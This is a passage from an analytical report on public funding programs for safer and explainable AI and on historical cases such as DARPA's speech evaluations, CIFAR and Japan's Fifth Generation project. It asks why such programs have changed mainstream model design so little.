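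In practice, NSFC funds a much broader range of topics. In 2024 they included brain-inspired models, new network designs, multimodal generative models and better ways to train large models, according to a call circulated by Hong Kong Baptist University. AI safety was one of 11 topics for small grants. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also notes, in its translation of the *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, that the plan supports large generative models as well as alternatives to them. A researcher could therefore get funding from a plan for explainable AI to improve opaque models.

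The grants are also modest. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics told its researchers in 2024 that small projects could receive up to 800,000 yuan (roughly $110,000) over three years, and larger ones about 3 million yuan over four. The plan has a third category, of about 12 million yuan, for integrating results, but NSFC funded no projects in it that year. This money can pay for theory and small experiments, but not for testing whether rules and learning still combine well in a very large model.

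SPRIND has enough money to fund a more serious attempt. In July 2026 it announced that ten teams from five European countries could each receive up to €26.5 million (SPRIND, 2026). Each team starts with €3 million, and SPRIND will drop teams along the way. Its €125 million could fund at most four of them in full. In autumn 2028 it plans to choose up to three winners, which would then try to raise €1 billion each.

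Like CLARA, the competition is looking for new paradigms. SPRIND required entries to offer a plausible tenfold improvement on at least one important measure. It let teams choose their own designs, and its stated goal is to build companies that can compete with American and Chinese ones. A system that cost a tenth as much to run but was no easier to understand than current ones could presumably win.

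SPRIND is still worth watching for anyone who wants safer designs, because it is the only one of the six programs that plans a route from a small prototype to a company with the money to train a leading model. A similar competition could require evidence of safety as well as performance. Without that requirement, a successful new design might set safety back for a while, because researchers would have to find out which of their current tools still worked on it.

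### An alignment fund that OpenAI helps to pay for

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The institute says the fund grew from £15 million to £27 million as other governments, companies and charities joined, and that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. ARIA is also a partner.

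More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and made its first 60 grants, which would average about £450,000 each if they used the whole fund. About one applicant in thirteen succeeded, which suggests that a lack of money limited this research more than a lack of interested people. The institute offers up to £1 million to researchers in many fields and lets them work on either the present design or a different one.

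OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the total, and this is the only one of the six programs that a leading developer is known to help fund. A company is more likely to read research it has paid for, and if OpenAI adopted one of the resulting methods, the project would reach rung 3. But the contribution does not commit OpenAI to using anything, and a fund that depends on developers may hesitate to support work that would make their main products look like a mistake. The institute could reduce that risk by publishing how it chose among the 101 finalists. It made the first grants only in early 2026, so it is too soon to judge the research.

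## When has public funding changed the direction of AI research?

Unlike most of the programs for safer AI, some older public programs have had decades to show their effects. Five of these older programs, none of them about safety, are a useful test of what public money can do. The test is whether researchers and companies took up an approach that most of them had ignored.

| Program | Dates | Money | What the funder did | What followed |
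|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's speech and language evaluations | From the mid-1980s | Contracts with 16 groups in 1991 | Shared data, hidden tests and published scores | Statistical methods displaced hand-written rules |
| CIFAR's neural network program (Canada) | From 2004 | Well under $1 million a year at first | Paid for a small group to meet and train students | Members of the group led the shift to deep learning |
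| DARPA's driverless car races | 2004 and 2005 | Prizes of $1 million and $2 million | Set a course and a date | Five vehicles finished, and an industry grew from the teams |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | About 54 billion yen, or over $400 million | Built special computers for logic programs | Working machines that few people wanted |
| Strategic Computing (DARPA) | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Tried to combine many technologies in three military systems | Useful parts, but no intelligent machines |

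The two most expensive programs changed the direction of AI research the least. The other funders may have run better programs, or they may have happened to back the methods that won because computers became cheaper and data more plentiful.

### Charles Wayne's answer to a funding winter

In 1966 a committee led by John Pierce of Bell Labs published a sceptical report on machine translation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for the subject for some twenty years. Pierce later made similar criticisms of speech recognition, a field he thought relied on glamour and deceit. The charge was hard to answer because a laboratory could rehearse a demonstration with ten sentences, and the officials watching could not tell whether the machine would understand any others.

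Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, restarted funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s with a plan that could withstand this criticism. Every team would take the same test, on material it had never seen. Church (2017) argues in *Emerging trends* that no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time.

Researchers then disagreed about how to make a computer understand speech. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell had recommended using many kinds of knowledge, from acoustics to meaning, and DARPA paid several laboratories to try this. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay system had a specialist module for each kind of knowledge, while two other systems there, Dragon and Harpy, treated the whole problem as a single search for the best-matching sequence of words. Linguists and AI experts doubted that such simple models could represent language (Huang, Baker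 and Reddy, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, 2014).

Suppose a speech recognizer has to distinguish "to" from "two" after the word "flights". A rule-based system needs a hand-written grammar that excludes one of them. A statistical system instead uses counts of how often each word follows "flights" in its training text. If "to" follows it 200 times in every 1,000 and "two" follows it once, and both fit the sound equally well, then "to" is 200 times as likely. More text improves the estimate. A hidden Markov model applies the same idea to sound. It represents a word as a chain of unseen states that produce different sounds with different probabilities, and software estimates those probabilities from recordings.

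### A hidden test, step by step

From 1990 one of DARPA's main tasks was the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), in which people asked a computer about flights in their own words. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, ran the tests. Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues (1992), in *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results*, describe one round:

1. Five laboratories recorded people asking about flights and pooled the recordings. NIST held back about a fifth of them.
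2. On 6 January NIST sent out a disc of unseen recordings, about 200 from each laboratory. It did not reveal which questions the flight database could answer.
3. Each team ran its system once and emailed the output to NIST by 6 a.m. on 20 January.
4. NIST scored all the teams with the same software and released provisional results four days later. The teams then challenged the answer key 122 times, and the adjudicators changed it for 125 of the 971 recordings.
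5. NIST released the official results on 5 February, and the teams met later that month to discuss them.

The main score for speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "show me the morning flights from Boston to Denver please" and the system writes "show me a morning flights from Austin to Denver". The system got two of the ten words wrong and missed one, so the error rate is 30 per cent. In February 1992 the teams' rates on answerable questions ranged from 6.2 to 13.8 per cent.

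Polishing a few examples was pointless because nobody knew which questions would be on the hidden test. Teams could see from the published scores who had done better, and they could learn how at the meeting. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (Makhoul and Schwartz, 1994) reports that on an earlier DARPA task, with a 1,000-word naval vocabulary, teams took a test every six to nine months and methods that worked soon appeared in rival systems. Explainable AI dropped its common test problems, so its teams had no such ranking to react to.

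Shared data mattered as much as the score. Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development* describes DARPA's standard division of recordings into sets for training, tuning and final testing. Teams with hand-written rules could search the training recordings for gaps in their grammars, but statistical teams got much more out of each new batch because they could feed all of it to their software. DARPA was therefore never quite neutral between the two approaches, even though anyone could enter.

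### What the score rewarded

ATIS also scored understanding by whether the system retrieved the right flight information. This is easier than getting every word right, since confusing "a" with "the" rarely changes the answer. *The Roles of Language Processing in a Spoken Language Interface* reports that the error rate for understanding fell threefold in less than two years. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994) gives the figures for the next two rounds. The table shows how often the best system failed to give a correct answer to a spoken question.

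| Round | Questions that made sense alone | Questions that depended on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| First spoken tests | About 30% (estimated from the later threefold fall) | No comparable figure |
| Late 1992 | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| Late 1993 | 8.9% | 17.5% |

The increase in the last column may reflect a harder test rather than worse systems. By late 1993 the database covered 46 cities instead of nine, and NIST was probably counting more of the difficult questions as answerable. This problem is common in long-running tests, because they have to change as teams outgrow them, and the scores are then no longer comparable.

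Developers also responded to the details of the scoring, which can make systems less cautious as well as more accurate. Through 1992 a system lost two points for a wrong answer and one for "no answer", so it would lose fewer points on average by declining whenever it was less than 50 per cent sure of its answer. Before the 1993 tests DARPA's program manager made the two penalties equal. Guessing could no longer lose more points than declining, and the systems almost stopped declining.

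Some participants also suspected rivals of padding their answers. If a user asks for the cheapest flight to Denver, a system that lists every detail of every flight will probably include the right answer. Researchers at SRI therefore set an upper limit on what a correct answer could contain, the kind of fix that scoring rules need for as long as people compete under them.

Good scores on one task may not carry over to others. *The Roles of Language Processing in a Spoken Language Interface* asks whether researchers had only become better at answering questions about flights, and notes that nobody had a measure of how well a system could move to a new subject. Ordinary conversation was much harder. ISIP, a university speech research group, reports that before 1997, word error rates on recorded telephone conversations were still 45.4 per cent in one project and 53.7 per cent in another.

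### How much credit DARPA deserves

Hidden Markov models, the method that prevailed in speech recognition, originated outside DARPA. Makhoul and Schwartz trace them to mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the late 1960s. IBM and Carnegie Mellon were using them for speech in the 1970s, and AT&T and the research company BBN began after a workshop in 1980. Only a handful of organisations worldwide worked on them before DARPA's program started in 1984, but within a decade they dominated in dozens of laboratories. Makhoul and Schwartz credit this spread both to the method's success and to DARPA's regular tests, though they worked together at BBN and Makhoul had benefited from DARPA's money.

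The change in language research was even faster. In *Overview of the Fifth DARPA Speech and Natural Language Workshop*, Marcus (1992) counted the share of natural language papers at DARPA's workshops that used statistical methods based on large collections of text. It was 20 per cent at the first workshop, 30 per cent at the next two, 50 per cent in 1991 and above 90 per cent in 1992. Most of the people at these workshops had DARPA funding, so the figures describe the researchers DARPA funded better than the whole field.

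Marcus is less reliable on speech. He writes that error rates had fallen by a factor of two to three every year for five years, a total fall of at least 32-fold. At that rate, a system with a 6 per cent error rate in 1992 would have had one of more than 190 per cent five years earlier. Makhoul and Schwartz's estimate of a fivefold fall in five years is much more believable.

The tests also influenced people whom DARPA did not pay. Wayne (1991), in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, notes that AT&T took part voluntarily. By 1993, volunteers also came from Canada, France, Germany and Britain. A French group had the lowest error rate on the main dictation test, although its lead over a Cambridge team was not statistically significant. Cambridge University Engineering Department says its system showed that desktop dictation was possible, and that companies such as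 Dragon and IBM then turned ideas from such research into products. DARPA got some of the best speech researchers in Europe to work on its problem for the price of preparing and scoring a test.

Researchers who never entered a test also needed the data. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the Linguistic Data Consortium was founded in 1992 in response to a shortage of data that researchers could share. It became a permanent archive for DARPA's recordings, so their value did not depend on how long any one program lasted.

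There is also a good case for giving companies more of the credit. Kenneth Church, who had worked at AT&T, names IBM and AT&T among the sources of the statistical revival in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011). He recalls that he and his colleagues only wanted "a seat at the table" when they founded a workshop on large text collections in 1993. The workshop grew into EMNLP, now one of the field's main conferences. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) describes the 1990s as a return to ideas from the 1950s, in a field whose fashions have changed repeatedly. The revival might have happened without Wayne, but his tests gave the statisticians a way to win the argument.

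### A small club for an unfashionable idea

In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that gets much of its money from governments, started a program on neural networks, which most AI researchers then thought had little future. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto led the program, and Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among its members. CIFAR paid mainly for the members to meet, exchange ideas and train students, and it set no test and required no product. Other funders paid for most of the members' research, so the work cost more than the program's small budget.

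In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train neural networks with many layers by preparing one layer at a time. In 2012 he and two students entered a network in the ImageNet competition, in which software had to identify the main object in a photograph. Their network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Most researchers in computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years.

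CIFAR's long-term support kept deep learning research going, but results on a shared test persuaded everyone else. CIFAR's members did not have to win the argument in principle, because their critics already trusted the test scores. The organisers of ImageNet kept the test labels secret, much as NIST had. Similarly, in speech recognition, Huang and colleagues credit researchers at Toronto and Microsoft with pioneering the deep learning methods that cut error rates on telephone conversations, a task on which DARPA-funded teams had competed for years.

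CIFAR's contribution is easy to exaggerate, because other people were clearly close to the same result. In 2011 a Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber, which was not part of the program, used deep networks running on graphics chips to win a contest on recognising traffic signs. CIFAR's support probably made the result come sooner, and it helped decide who had trained students when companies started hiring.

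### Seven miles, then 132

DARPA scored its driverless car races even more simply. In the first race, on 13 March 2004, the agency offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a 142-mile desert course without a driver. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after about seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

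Stanley depended heavily on machine learning. Its lasers could measure the ground only a short distance ahead, which limited its speed. The software therefore learned how the smooth ground near the vehicle appeared in the camera image, searched the rest of the image for similar ground, and sped up if the way ahead looked clear. It kept updating what it had learned as the surface changed from gravel to dried mud.

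The armed forces had wanted the technology most, but the Pentagon missed Congress's goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The industry developed outside the military. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009 with engineers from several of the race teams. That project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. DARPA's prize money was tiny compared with what companies later spent, but those companies learned from the races that the problem was solvable and whom to hire.

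### Two large bets on design

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project and chose its design in advance, on the assumption that future computers would work mainly by logical inference. In logic programming, a person writes facts and rules, such as "Aiko is Ken's mother" and "a mother is a parent", and the computer uses them to answer questions like "Who is Ken's parent?" The project brought together researchers from Japan's main electronics companies to build machines in which many processors made such inferences at once.

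The engineers built the machines and a language for programming them, but by 1992 ordinary computers had improved so much that few customers had a reason to buy special ones. Even if a special machine began with a tenfold speed advantage, ordinary computers that doubled in speed every 18 months would catch up in about five years, halfway through a ten-year project. Logic programming also turned out to be poorly suited to speech, vision and translation, where the difficulty lies in handling noisy data rather than drawing conclusions from clean facts. The ministry gave the software away when the project ended.

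Japan's Fifth Generation project had more effect on governments than on AI. Alarm about Japan helped persuade Congress to pay for Strategic Computing, which DARPA launched in 1983. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. All three needed roughly simultaneous advances in vision, speech, expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human experts) and computer hardware.

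Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes how DARPA's program failed to connect its parts. DARPA's director wanted impressive machines to show Congress, while the head of its computing office cared more about the underlying technology, and later managers changed the priorities again. In 1985 the program's autonomous vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at roughly walking pace. DARPA ended that project within a few years and moved much of the program's effort into faster computers. Some parts were useful, including parallel computers and an expert system that helped the Pacific Fleet plan ship deployments.

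DARPA's 1984 speech program changed its field, unlike the agency's autonomous vehicle and pilot's assistant projects, which had access to the same generation of computers. Speech teams could fail a test, copy the methods of a team that had passed, and try again within a year. They also didn't have to wait for another group's vision system to work. Speech recognition may also have been an easier problem.

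### Would cheaper computers have done it anyway?

Huang and colleagues think statistical learning, backed by computing power and huge amounts of data, did the most to advance speech recognition. They describe Dragon's dictation software, which took 15 years to develop, as a success of simplified methods that could run on the desktop computers of the day. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more generally in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods able to exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge, whatever researchers would prefer.

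Several of the five cases support this view. DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle in both 1985 and 2005, and computers became perhaps 10,000 times more powerful in between, assuming their speed doubled every 18 months. Neural networks for speech recognition are an even better example. Nelson Morgan's group presented a system combining neural networks and hidden Markov models at the workshop on the 1993 tests, but more conventional systems had the lowest error rates in the main dictation test. Around 2010, much larger networks in the same role clearly won. The idea and the kind of test were similar, and the main changes were in computing power, data and training methods.

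Faster computers do not explain everything, though. The second desert race came 19 months after the first, enough time for computing power to double about once, yet the best distance rose from seven miles to 132. Teams had learned from a public failure and had a date to work towards. Among DARPA's language researchers, the share of papers that were statistical rose from 20 to over 90 per cent in about three years. Computers became perhaps four to eight times faster in that time, but researchers who wrote rules could use them too.

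Makhoul and Schwartz's account of the fivefold fall in speech errors helps to separate the causes. Two improvements each halved the error rate. One was to model each sound differently according to its neighbours, and the other was to measure how the sound was changing. Two more improvements, in handling the joins between words and in estimating probabilities, each removed about a fifth of the errors. If the four gains multiplied, the remaining error would be

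0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16

or about a sixth of the original. That would account for the whole fall without giving any separate credit to computers. But researchers could develop these ideas quickly only because faster machines and better search methods let them run a large experiment overnight. And they could tell which ideas worked because everyone used the same recordings.

The growth in data also depended partly on public funding. Doddington explains that recording spontaneous questions about flights was too expensive to produce as much data as speech research needed. DARPA's community therefore turned to people reading aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*, but someone still had to choose the sentences, record the speakers and organise the results. In 1990, before the web made text and pictures abundant, public money supplied data that researchers lacked.

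Statistical methods would probably have displaced hand-written rules without DARPA, since IBM and AT&T were already using them, and deep learning would probably have arrived without CIFAR. Both shifts might have taken several more years. The funders influenced when the shifts happened, who had the skills and what counted as success, which is a lot of influence for the money. But all three successful programs supported methods that were improving as computers became cheaper. None of the five got an industry to adopt a design against that trend. Fifth Generation tried hardest to do so, and it was also the program most like today's proposals to build AI out of logic.

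That comparison is discouraging for CLARA, but less so for formal verification. In 1992, more computing power did little to help prove a large program correct, because people had to find most of the proof themselves. Now that Claude can write 180 million lines of proof, cheaper computing makes verification easier.

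## Why have these programs changed so little in mainstream deep learning?

Public funders have changed the direction of AI research before, but no safety program has yet changed how the leading developers design their models. Six explanations are plausible. More than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Scale: the programs were too small | Larger programs change more |
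| Timing: fixed plans fell behind the technology | Programs do better in slow-moving fields, or when they can change course |
| Audience: the results were for people who don't design models | Developers use work that is aimed at them |
| Performance: the alternatives cost accuracy or generality | Companies adopt a safer design once it matches the usual one |
| Measurement: no shared score showed a safer design winning | Programs with a common test shift their fields |
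| Lock-in: chips, software and skills favour the dominant design | Designs that suit existing chips spread and others stall, whatever their merits |

The programs already described provide only a rough test of these predictions, because there are about a dozen of them and they differ in many ways.

### Ten hours of Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The quarter had 2,208 hours, so the company took in about $7.7 million an hour. At $1.30 to the pound, the £59 million for Safeguarded AI is about $77 million:

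$77 million ÷ $7.7 million an hour = 10 hours

The result is 9.6 hours at $1.25 to the pound and 10.3 hours at $1.35. The table repeats the calculation for other public spending, including DARPA's Electronics Resurgence Initiative, a chip research program. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts that program's budget at $1.5 billion.

| Public spending | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to take in as much |
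|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | $73.4 million | 9.5 hours |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 10 hours |
| Largest possible award to a CLARA team | $2 million | 16 minutes |
| National Deep Inference Fabric (shared research computing) | $9 million | 70 minutes |
| Electronics Resurgence Initiative | $1.5 billion | 8 days |

The difference in computing is even larger. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 100,000 times what NSF is paying for the National Deep Inference Fabric. The gap is also growing fast. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, a rate at which it would take in ARIA's £59 million in five days.

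But Japan's Fifth Generation project had less influence than Canada's neural network program despite being much larger, so size alone doesn't explain influence. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that Japan spent ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. The IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models of the project's parallel inference machine, one with 512 processors. CIFAR spent roughly $1 million a year on the Canadian program over its first decade. The Economist's *The founding of Maple Valley* (2017) argues that Canada couldn't compete with American research funding and made openness to unorthodox ideas its advantage.

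Japan's project was also small compared with the country's industry. It spent an average of about ¥4.9 billion a year, while the electronics and communications industry spent ¥2,150 billion on research and development in 1990, according to the encyclopedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*. The project's spending was therefore about 0.2 per cent of the industry's. Someone could fairly blame scale for the project's limited influence, but that would make Canada's success harder to explain.

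Canada succeeded with little money because the experiments that changed people's minds were cheap. Hooker describes a Google team that used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips, which a university could easily afford. A program therefore needs enough money for a convincing experiment, even if it can't match the industry's spending. Such experiments have become much more expensive for anyone who wants to replace the design of a large language model.

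### Four-year plans in a fast-moving field

The Explainable AI teams started work in May 2017. In June, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. That November, DARPA still planned to run the program until 2021, and the teams spent much of that time on image classifiers and game-playing agents. Bad timing is a large part of why the program's toolkit was of little use to the companies that built ChatGPT and its rivals.

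The field's move from images to language doesn't explain why companies made so little use of the results before then. Image classifiers were important commercial products throughout the program, and their developers could have adopted its methods. Adoption can also be slow in a stable field. Helicopter software changes slowly, and HACMS had excellent results, yet the armed services were still running trials of its tools eight years later. Bau's methods remained useful after the move to language because they dealt with networks in general.

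ARIA could change its plans, and did, but this took it further from its original aim. When Dalrymple explained the change, he suggested a formally verified firewall as a demonstration. According to ARIA, one of his reasons was that AI was changing society sooner than expected, so the program had to have an impact sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical industries. This reasoning is sensible, but a manager who follows it will keep choosing projects that produce results quickly, and a new way of building AI is unlikely to be one of them.

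A four-year program is too slow to keep up with products, and it also ends before an unfashionable idea can mature. CIFAR supported research for far longer. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) reports that Hinton joined CIFAR's research community in 1987. That was 17 years before its neural network program began and 25 years before his team's ImageNet result.

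### Explanations for analysts and compliance officers

Gunning and Aha describe Explainable AI as a program for end users. CLARA has a similar audience. Grosof wants people who aren't experts in logic, such as compliance officers, to understand its proofs, and he suggests applying CLARA to wargaming, military targeting and supply chains. These users need good explanations, but they don't choose a language model's architecture. The engineers who choose it want to know how much a change will improve the model for a given amount of computing, and few of the experiments that DARPA paid for could provide that information.

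The intended audience affected who used the results. Researchers at AI companies read Bau's work, which he wrote for other researchers. Confiance.ai wrote for manufacturers, who helped to evaluate and maintain its software.

However, an important case counts against the audience explanation for why these programs have not changed the design of leading models. In 2025 a team at OpenAI, one of the few companies that choose the dominant design, developed a readable kind of language model. The team needed no handover to reach the right audience, but it still concluded that the company could not build its best models this way.

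### What a readable language model costs

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, started from the idea that a network is hard to read because every neuron is connected to so many others. They removed most of the connections:

1. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, their software set all but the largest weights to zero, and it kept fewer and fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.
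2. They chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark.
3. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. What remained was the circuit for that task.
4. They worked out three of these circuits by hand, which took about a day each.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. Later in the network, an attention component copies the type from the opening mark. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

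Reading a circuit also let the team predict a mistake. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long enough list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Explainable AI's user studies rarely showed anyone so precisely when a system would fail.

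However, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Hooker cites an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020. At that price, a readable model of the same ability would have cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion. Computing is cheaper now, but even at a tenth of the price, the lower figure would be $120 million, about one and a half times Safeguarded AI's whole budget. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year after the experiment, still describes the method as much more expensive than ordinary training and hard to scale up.

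A less demanding kind of readability may have far smaller drawbacks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights built by the start-up Guide Labs. The team includes Julius Adebayo, lead author of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

Steerling has a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts just before its output. The score of each possible next word is the exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from an unnamed part of the layer. Suppose "aspirin" gets 3 points from "pain relief", 1 from "pharmacy" and 0.5 from the unnamed part, for a total of 4.5. If a user switches off "pain relief", the score drops to 1.5 and another word will probably score higher.

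Steerling's average benchmark results were within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained with roughly two to 16 times as much computing. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold, and found that the penalty from adding the concept layer was small and did not grow with more computing. If that holds for larger models, companies can no longer say that making a model readable always carries a large penalty.

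One reason for caution is that Guide Labs sells this approach and chose its own measures of readability. Another is that leading models probably use thousands of times as much computing as Steerling did. Also, a user can see which concepts produced a word, but the network that chooses those concepts is still opaque. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling and a conventional model, Qwen 2.5 7B, partly by overwriting Steerling's concepts with chosen values. It concluded that methods for reading and adjusting a model's internals could not correct the model's errors, even when its internal representations were nearly perfect.

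Matching an existing system's performance may not be enough for adoption either. Rudin's three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, but it does not appear to have replaced COMPAS in the courts. A court that already has a contract, trained staff and a familiar score has little reason to switch to a tool that is no more accurate.

### Two readable models and no way to compare them

The work at OpenAI and Guide Labs also shows how poorly researchers measure readability and ability. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues count the connections in the smallest circuit that can do a task. At Guide Labs, Madsen and colleagues measure, among other things, how well their model predicts concepts and how much of its output passes through the named ones. OpenAI tested ability by prediction error on Python code, while Guide Labs used standard benchmarks. These results don't show how much extra readability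 OpenAI's far more expensive method provides. A company that wanted the most readable model for a given budget would have to run its own comparison.

The history of AI fits the measurement explanation well. Speech recognition, computer vision and driverless cars each had a public test, and each field changed direction within a few years of a clear win on its test. By contrast, the Explainable AI program dropped its shared problems, and CLARA's teams will mostly choose their own problems.

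A common test helps a design only if the design does well on it. A common test in 1992 would have shown Japan's inference machines losing to ordinary computers, and the project would have ended in the same way. HACMS had the clearest test of any safety program and passed it, but adoption was still slow because customers had to learn new tools and pay for them. A shared score for safer AI would show whether any alternative was close to beating mainstream designs, which would be useful to know even if none was.

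### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available computers and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but the processors of the time were bad at the huge numbers of simple multiplications that neural networks need. Networks with many layers became practical only in the 2000s, when researchers began to train them on graphics chips. Manufacturers had developed these chips for video games, and no funder had planned their use for neural networks.

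Chips may now be holding back other ideas in the same way. Hooker cites capsule networks, a design meant to help image recognition cope with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the graphics chips and specialised processors that most AI researchers use. Designing a chip for them would typically have cost $30 million to $80 million and taken two to three years. Hardware makers want to be confident that a use will last more than three years before they invest in it.

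OpenAI's readable models face a similar problem. Suppose a layer has a million weights and only 1,000 are nonzero. A computer that could skip the zeros without extra work would need 1,000 multiplications for each word. But graphics chips are fast because they multiply whole grids of numbers at once, so standard software multiplies by the zeros too. Hooker expected new chips or software to correct this within a few generations. Five years later, Gao and colleagues still saw room for better software, but thought that networks with scattered zeros were unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. Some of the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty therefore comes from hardware and some from the method itself, but nobody has worked out how much comes from each.

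It is hard to tell how much of the transformer's dominance comes from lock-in and how much from performance. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the hardware lottery affected which ideas became cheap and convenient enough to dominate research, but it never proved that other designs were better than the transformer.

Some evidence suggests that lock-in is weaker than it seems. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) reports that chip makers adapted their products to new kinds of image generator only after those designs were established, and that the designers had rarely considered hardware limits beforehand. However, all of those designs relied on the same basic multiplications. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the dominance of graphics chips in training partly to their generality, and associates lock-in more with specialised chips.

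The best evidence comes from Japan, where the government built computers especially for logic. The machines worked but the approach still failed, which suggests that unsuitable hardware was not what had held logic back. Logic also had the advantage in software for decades. Hooker notes that until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, languages well suited to logic and awkward for neural networks. Neural networks still won, so lock-in can apparently delay a better design for a long time without stopping it permanently.

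Some safer designs avoid the problem. Steerling's concept layer uses the same kind of arithmetic as the rest of the model. Grosof points to research that turns logical rules into grids of numbers, so that a computer can reason by multiplying them repeatedly. For example, if a fuel shortage makes a convoy late and a late convoy leaves a depot empty, the first multiplication derives the late convoy and the second derives the empty depot. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, because software written for an unusual chip helps create a market for it.

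### Were the alternatives simply worse?

One view is that companies ignored the alternative designs simply because they were worse, and that no program, however well designed, could have gotten them adopted.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. OpenAI had the advantages that public programs lack, yet its readable models were still far too expensive. DARPA's own case for CLARA lists "narrow applicability" as a disadvantage of automated reasoning and "broad applicability" as an advantage of machine learning. AI companies are also under commercial pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and that expensive short-term computing was the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million. A company under that pressure is unlikely to choose a design that needs even twice the computing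 unless customers demand it or the law requires it.

People often defend designs that look worse today by pointing out that neural networks once looked worse too, but this defense is weaker than it sounds because people remember the neglected ideas that won. Neural networks lost DARPA's main dictation test in 1993, and a funder who took that result as final would have missed the most important development in the field. But most neglected ideas stay neglected, often for good reasons, and the example of neural networks doesn't show which of today's will succeed.

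Public programs have hardly tested alternative designs. The Explainable AI program funded little work on readable models, and CLARA's awards are small. Failure after so little effort is much weaker evidence against a design than failure after a serious attempt at scale.

Whether a design is "worse" also depends on who is judging. A buyer pays for a model that answers well, but some of the harm from its unpredictable failures falls on other people. A design could be 10 per cent less accurate and still be better for society if its failures were rarer and easier to catch. That benefit to society doesn't make companies more likely to adopt the design, so their choices are poor evidence of its overall value.

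The deflationary view is convincing for fully readable language models, and probably for systems built mainly from logic. It doesn't fit formal verification, where the results were good but writing the proofs took a lot of labour until AI could do it. It is too early to tell whether it fits partly readable models such as Steerling.

### Which explanations hold up

Performance is the strongest explanation for why companies haven't changed how they design leading models (rung 4 of the influence ladder). Researchers switched quickly when a new method clearly won on a test they trusted, but no safer design has beaten a leading language model on such a test. Lock-in probably widens the performance gap, by an unknown amount. Problems with scale and measurement could have kept a promising alternative from being noticed, though they didn't make the alternatives themselves worse. No program could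 afford to try one at full size, and no common score would have drawn attention to it.

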